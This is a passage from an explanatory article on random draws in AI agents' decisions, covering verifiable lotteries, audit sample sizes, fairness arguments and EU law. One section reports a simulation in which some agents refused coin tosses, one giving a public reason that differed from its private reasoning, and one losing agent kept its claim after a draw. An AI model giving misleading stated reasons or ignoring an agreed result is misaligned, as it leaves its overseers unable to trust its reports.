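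NIST signs and time-stamps each string and includes a hash of the one before, so even NIST can't alter an old string unnoticed. But NIST can still know a new string shortly before everyone else. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust the beacon because the National Security Agency had very likely used a backdoor in a different random number generator that NIST had standardized. Organizers can depend less on NIST by mixing its string with numbers from other sources. The beacon publishes one string a minute, which is too slow for two robots blocking each other in a corridor.

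Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers permanent residence to about 50,000 immigrants a year. The lottery's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. The first results announced for fiscal year 2012 were also wrong because of programming errors. Publishing the code would not have been enough because, as Kroll explained in a post for LSE, a reviewer could see that the code called for a random choice but could not confirm that the right person had won. Agents that take random numbers from the operating system have the same problem unless they record them.

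In the proposed redesign, the State Department would commit to its software and to the applications in advance. A public ceremony or outside organizations would help supply the seed. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications, produces the announced winners. The proof would not reveal who applied.

### What a fair draw can't prove

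Even this design can't easily show that every entry belongs to a real applicant. Kroll and colleagues point out that an operator could add fake entries and give the winning places to whomever it liked. A commitment may also contain nonsense, or its owner may refuse to open it. Either failure exposes misconduct but doesn't reveal what the owner was hiding.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that randomization and similar tools can't guarantee an absence of bias, because bias often originates in society rather than in the code. If an agent's program wrongly rates one group's requests as less urgent, a fair draw among the "urgent" requests still excludes that group.

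A random draw also does not ensure that the loser complies. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which AI agents assign employees to two tasks. Two data scientists want the same task because the other means working with a colleague who has harassed them. Of 80 runs with strict confidentiality instructions, 11 included a message suggesting a coin toss or drawing lots, and the agents tossed a coin in only two. In one, the losing agent had agreed beforehand to accept the result and did. In the other, the loser kept its claim and the task stayed unstaffed.

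Other agents refused to toss. One publicly dismissed the idea as a "do-over of a closed call", but privately reasoned that a toss gave its employee a 50% chance of the forbidden pairing. Taraz and colleagues present these cases as examples and draw no quantitative conclusions from them. The refusals were arguably reasonable, because neither outcome would have been acceptable if someone had chosen it outright, and so the first safeguard rules out the toss.

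When both outcomes are acceptable, the system that controls the resource should enforce the result of the draw. For example, a scheduling board that accepts a claim only from the winner doesn't depend on the loser's cooperation.

### How many decisions an audit needs

An outside auditor who can't see the draws has to count actions. Suppose a company declares that its agent delays 20% of orders, and the auditor wants to detect a true rate of 30%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. If *p*₀ is the declared rate and *p*₁ the true one, the standard formula for the number of decisions is

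*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and 0.842 comes from the 80% detection rate. The two terms in the numerator are 0.658 and 0.386. Dividing their sum by 0.1 gives 10.44, and squaring that gives about 109 decisions.

That number is easy to collect for a busy agent, but it grows quickly as actions become rarer. In each row of the table, the agent acts 50% more often than declared.

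| Declared rate | True rate | Decisions the auditor needs | Times the agent takes the action meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 109 | 33 |
| 2% | 3% | About 1,400 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | About 28,600 | 43 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | About 286,000 | 43 |

Forty-three occurrences are tolerable if the action is a late delivery, but if it is cutting off a hospital's power, the audit will come far too late. Waiting for a clean record doesn't help much either, because an auditor needs to see about 3,000 decisions without the action to be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million.

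Frequency counts therefore can't control rare, serious acts. The company should take such acts off the list or have a person approve each one. For less serious rare actions, verifiable draws let the auditor check cases one at a time. If the agent may delay an order only when the number is below 0.001, a single delay with a verified number of 0.4 proves a violation, so the auditor doesn't need to examine 28,600 decisions. The auditor can also run the draw code a million times in a test, though this won't show whether the deployed agent uses it correctly.

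An overall count can also hide unequal treatment, as in Foster's Gemini results, which looked fair only when combined. An agent that delays 30% of one company's orders and 10% of another's averages 20% if their volumes are equal. To detect that the first company's rate is above 20%, the auditor needs about 109 decisions on that company's orders alone. An auditor who tests 100 honest agents at the 5% level will wrongly flag about five, so the auditor should examine a flagged agent's logs before any penalty.

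### Equal claims and the demand for reasons

The customer with the cold dinner might accept that the draw was fair and still object to deciding by chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries using the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, choosing between them without a lottery overrides one patient's claim. A lottery gives the loser a real chance of getting the kidney, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

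Broome also argues that a slightly weaker claim should still carry some chance, so the odds should follow the strength of the claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this can be very unfair. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of surviving with it and the other with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient.

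Jain and colleagues propose holding the lottery only near the cut-off. If there are 100 places, for example, the 50 strongest applicants get places outright, and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50. They tested this on Swiss data, selecting unemployed people for job assistance based on predictions of who would otherwise be out of work for a year or more. Selection was only 0.8% less accurate than picking everyone from the top. They argue that randomizing loses less accuracy than people think, because the predictions were often wrong anyway.

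A candidate at the edge of such a draw can still gain or lose a lot from a tiny change in score. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a rule under which the chance of selection rises linearly with estimated quality, from 0 for weak candidates to 1 for strong ones, so a small change in a review changes a candidate's chance only slightly. The rule is also easy to announce in advance.

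Lotteries matter more when many organizations use the same software. If ten employers use one ranking, all ten may reject an applicant it ranks too low. If each employer instead gave that applicant an independent 25% chance, all ten would reject them only about 6% of the time. In one set of simulations by Jain and colleagues, when there were more than two organizations, randomizing at a 2% loss of expected accuracy reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. The employers have to draw separately, since a shared seed could lead all of them to reject the same person.

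Jain and colleagues don't think every decision should be made by lottery. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals. Similarly, two agents that disagree about whether a payment is fraudulent shouldn't settle it by tossing a coin.

The public is skeptical of deliberate randomness. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), Meyer, Kim and colleagues asked people what should happen when two equally accurate models disagree about someone. Choosing randomly was the least popular of six options, and participants preferred to leave the decision to a human expert. This doesn't show that people reject lotteries between equal claims, because the scenarios covered various tasks in which an expert might find the right answer. But *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) also reports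 strong public aversion to deliberate randomness, even though it argues that controlled variation is desirable where uniform decisions are the greater danger.

This aversion may come from the view that people deserve reasons. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, unless some other right requires a non-arbitrary one. The paper argues that this exception applies in medicine, where patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably from model to model.

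When two delivery robots draw lots to decide which goes first, the result can be explained to the losing customer only by citing the rule: both customers had equally strong claims, only one robot could go first, and the draw chose the other one. That explanation is adequate if the delay only meant a cold dinner. If one robot was carrying insulin, the claims weren't equal, and its company should have given it priority before any draw. Randomizing is therefore easiest to defend after the agents have compared all the reasons they can and found none that favors either party.

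### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to override a system's output or stop the system. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and certain safety functions, so a robot choosing a charging bay would usually fall outside these rules.

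These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). They will start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply are still unfinished.

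None of these articles treats randomized decisions differently or mentions seeds or draws. A coin-tossing program alone would probably not count as AI under the Act, but the same rules apply when it is part of a high-risk system. A company could arguably meet the logging duty without recording the numbers drawn, but it would then struggle to explain an incident. An employee whose oversight role includes overriding draws could use that power to favor a friend, so the log should record every override, who made it and why.

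People affected by a decision also have rights to information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the main ones. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 hasn't been postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system have, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

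The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that these rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that researchers dispute whether they give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The modernised Convention 108, a European data protection treaty, is worded more broadly and gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing.

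The GDPR does not exempt random decisions, so a software lottery for something as important as a job could fall under these rules. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) argues that people need to know the reasons, the underlying standards and the logic of a decision before they can contest it. For a lottery, that would mean disclosing why the organization held a draw, who entered, what the odds were and how to verify the result. A human reviewer could then correct a mistake about someone's claim and hold a new draw if the mistake had affected the odds. Holding a new draw only because the loser complained would be unfair to the winner.
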